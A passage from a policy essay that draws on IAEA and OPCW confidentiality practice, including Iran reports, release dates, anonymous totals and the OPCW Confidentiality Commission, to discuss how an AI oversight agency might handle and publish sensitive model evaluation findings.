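A more dependable protection is to write the main report as if a newspaper will quote it the next day. The IAEA partly followed this approach in its 2011 annex on Iran, where it gave a count of the governments behind many of the allegations without naming them.

The leak of the 2009 draft, whose caveat was in the introduction, also suggests putting a caveat in the same sentence as the finding, where it is more likely to survive. For an AI model, that sentence might read: "With its safeguards off, the model completed the attack in 3 of 20 attempts."

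Authors who expect a leak may write less. They may also move the important parts into spoken briefings, as apparently happened with Iran in 2009. A government that missed the briefing would know less than one that attended, and neither would have a written version to compare with the next report.

Dangerous transcripts and unrepaired weaknesses could go in a separate annex that far fewer people would read, which would reduce the pressure to cut material from the main report. A stricter arrangement lets Iran keep its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises. An AI inspector could similarly read the worst transcripts at the developer's office and send the agency only a conclusion, so the agency would have no copy to leak. But the developer would have to preserve the originals so that others could later check what the inspector had seen.

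Secret annexes also give rise to rumours, as ElBaradei found in 2009. The main report should therefore disclose that an annex exists, what kind of information it contains and who may read it. California already requires something similar when developers redact the risk assessments they publish.

### Release dates and the subject's consent

The Board released the South Korean report but not the Egyptian one. A fixed release date would have removed that inconsistency. It would also limit the advantage of anyone who leaks selected passages, because readers would know when they could see the rest.

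The Board released few papers under the two-year policy of 1996, so a set release date should take effect automatically unless a vote postpones it for a limited time. The power to postpone is necessary because an automatic date could fall during a war, as the Board's release of the Isfahan report did in March 2026.

AI findings need several release dates, because the four kinds of detail lose their sensitivity at different speeds. An agency could publish scores within weeks, while the model is still in use. It could withhold details of a security weakness until the developer had fixed it or a set deadline had passed, whichever came first. It would set no release date for usable know-how.

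Iran claims a veto over the release of reports about it, but it has quoted restricted reports when they were favourable. Giving AI developers the same veto would defeat much of the purpose of reporting, because they would probably quote selectively too, and the public would see mostly good results.

There is still an argument for getting developers' consent before publishing results where testing is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute depends on companies that could withdraw their models if they disliked how it published the results. A right of reply, like the one Iran exercises through its published circulars, would partly address that concern. An AI agency could give a developer two weeks to correct errors, then publish the finding with the reply attached. The deadline would stop the developer from blocking publication by answering slowly.

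### Anonymous totals

Counting problems without naming anyone could be a compromise between secrecy and publication, but it would probably hide AI companies less well than states, because very few companies build the most capable models. The Secretariat's tables for 2000 showed governments how often inspectors had missed their goals but did not identify any plant or country. With about 180 states under safeguards, a single unnamed state is fairly well hidden unless its published status changes, as Libya's did.

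**Illustration 2: one developer in six.** A hypothetical agency covers six developers, A to F. In its last summary, the agency reported that no model had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons. In the new one, it reports that one developer's model has. A reader combines this with some public facts.

| What the reader knows | Who it could be |
|---|---|
| One of the six crossed the threshold | A, B, C, D, E or F |
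| D, E and F have announced no new model since the last summary | A, B or C |
| B has published test results below the threshold | A or C |
| A has postponed a launch without giving a reason | Probably A |

Staff at C know their own results, so they would not need the last clue. Competitors might therefore identify the company before the public did.

The reader could also be wrong. D might have trained a model in secret and crossed the threshold while a software fault delayed A. The reader would then blame A for D's result, and the agency could not clear A without exposing D or further narrowing the list of candidates.

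Publishing a range would better conceal A's identity. If the summary said "fewer than three developers", readers could not use the clues in the table to single anyone out. But that wording would also cover a quarter in which no model crossed the threshold, and the public most needs to know whether any model did. Combining a full year's results would make guessing harder, but the warning might then come too late. With only six developers, naming the one concerned, after it has had time to reply, is usually fairer than publishing a total that leaves people guessing which one it was.

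### The confidentiality commission at the OPCW

These choices leave open what happens after a breach. The OPCW, whose model Iran recommended to the IAEA in 2021, has had a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality since 1997. Its 20 members, four from each of five regions, are experts in fields such as law, the chemical industry and data security. They serve two-year terms and do not represent their governments.

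The commission can hear three kinds of dispute: between a member state and the OPCW itself, between two member states that both choose to use it, and any other confidentiality dispute that the conference of all member states refers to it. OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) sets out the steps, although the list of documents on OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page includes a revision of November 2022, so some details may have changed:

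1. The complaining party files a claim that names the respondent, describes the breach, estimates the damage and asks for a remedy.
2. The respondent has 30 days to answer.
3. Within another 21 days, the chair offers mediation by one or more members of the commission.
4. If mediation fails, the commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts. With the parties' agreement, a panel of five can instead propose a settlement or decide the case by arbitration.
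5. After a fact-finding hearing or an attempt at settlement, the commission reports within 30 days on whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, what damage it did and how to remedy it.

The final report must not contain confidential information. The commission can put necessary details in a classified annex, a division that would also suit AI findings. The commission can also require the OPCW's Director-General to investigate a breach.

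The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an outside body, keeps the commission's records and passes on its documents. The commission recommended this in 1997 because giving the job to the OPCW's own lawyers could look like a conflict of interest when the OPCW was itself a party to a dispute. The IAEA has no such outside body for complaints about leaks. Iran sends its complaints to the Director General, whose own staff may be under suspicion.

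The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission seems never to have heard a real case. In May 2016 the OPCW said that nobody had called on the commission since its creation (OPCW, 2016). Its members have practised on invented disputes, including at their meetings in 2017 and 2018. In 2024 Melono, then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, announced another exercise, this time with staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and described the members as ready "if called upon" (*Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2024). The OPCW's member states noted the commission's latest yearly report in November 2025. Their own record of that session, *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (OPCW, 2025), mentions no dispute.

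The commission's lack of cases could mean that the OPCW protects information well. It could equally mean that states settle such matters privately or cannot find out who leaked. The rules offer some support for the last explanation, because a claim has to name a respondent, which a state cannot do if the leak is anonymous. The state could instead accuse the organisation of failing to protect its secrets. But if it suspected another government, it could go before the commission only with that government's agreement or a referral from the conference. Most leaks of the Iran reports probably came from governments, so the commission would be weakest against the most common kind of leak.

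Iran knows the OPCW's commission well. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Alireza Jahangiri, became the commission's chair in 2017, and another Iranian ambassador joined it in October 2025. Besides settling disputes, as the OPCW's commission does, the body Iran proposed in Vienna would monitor how the IAEA protects information and recommend improvements. Monitoring may be more useful than settling disputes, since a monitor could look for weaknesses before anyone knew whom to accuse.

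An AI agency would have to change the model in other ways. Companies cannot bring claims at the OPCW, so under the same rule a developer whose trade secret leaked would depend on its home government to bring one. The procedure is also slow for AI, since 51 days can pass before the chair offers mediation. The agency could still use it to assign responsibility and recommend a remedy for a stolen trade secret, but not to undo a leak of instructions for a weapon.

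Another OPCW rule may be more useful to copy. Melono told the commission that each member state must treat the information it receives according to its classification. The IAEA's Statute and its agreements with Iran place no such duty on governments. An AI agency could make that duty a condition of receiving findings and suspend the access of any government that broke it, though it would still need evidence of who had leaked.
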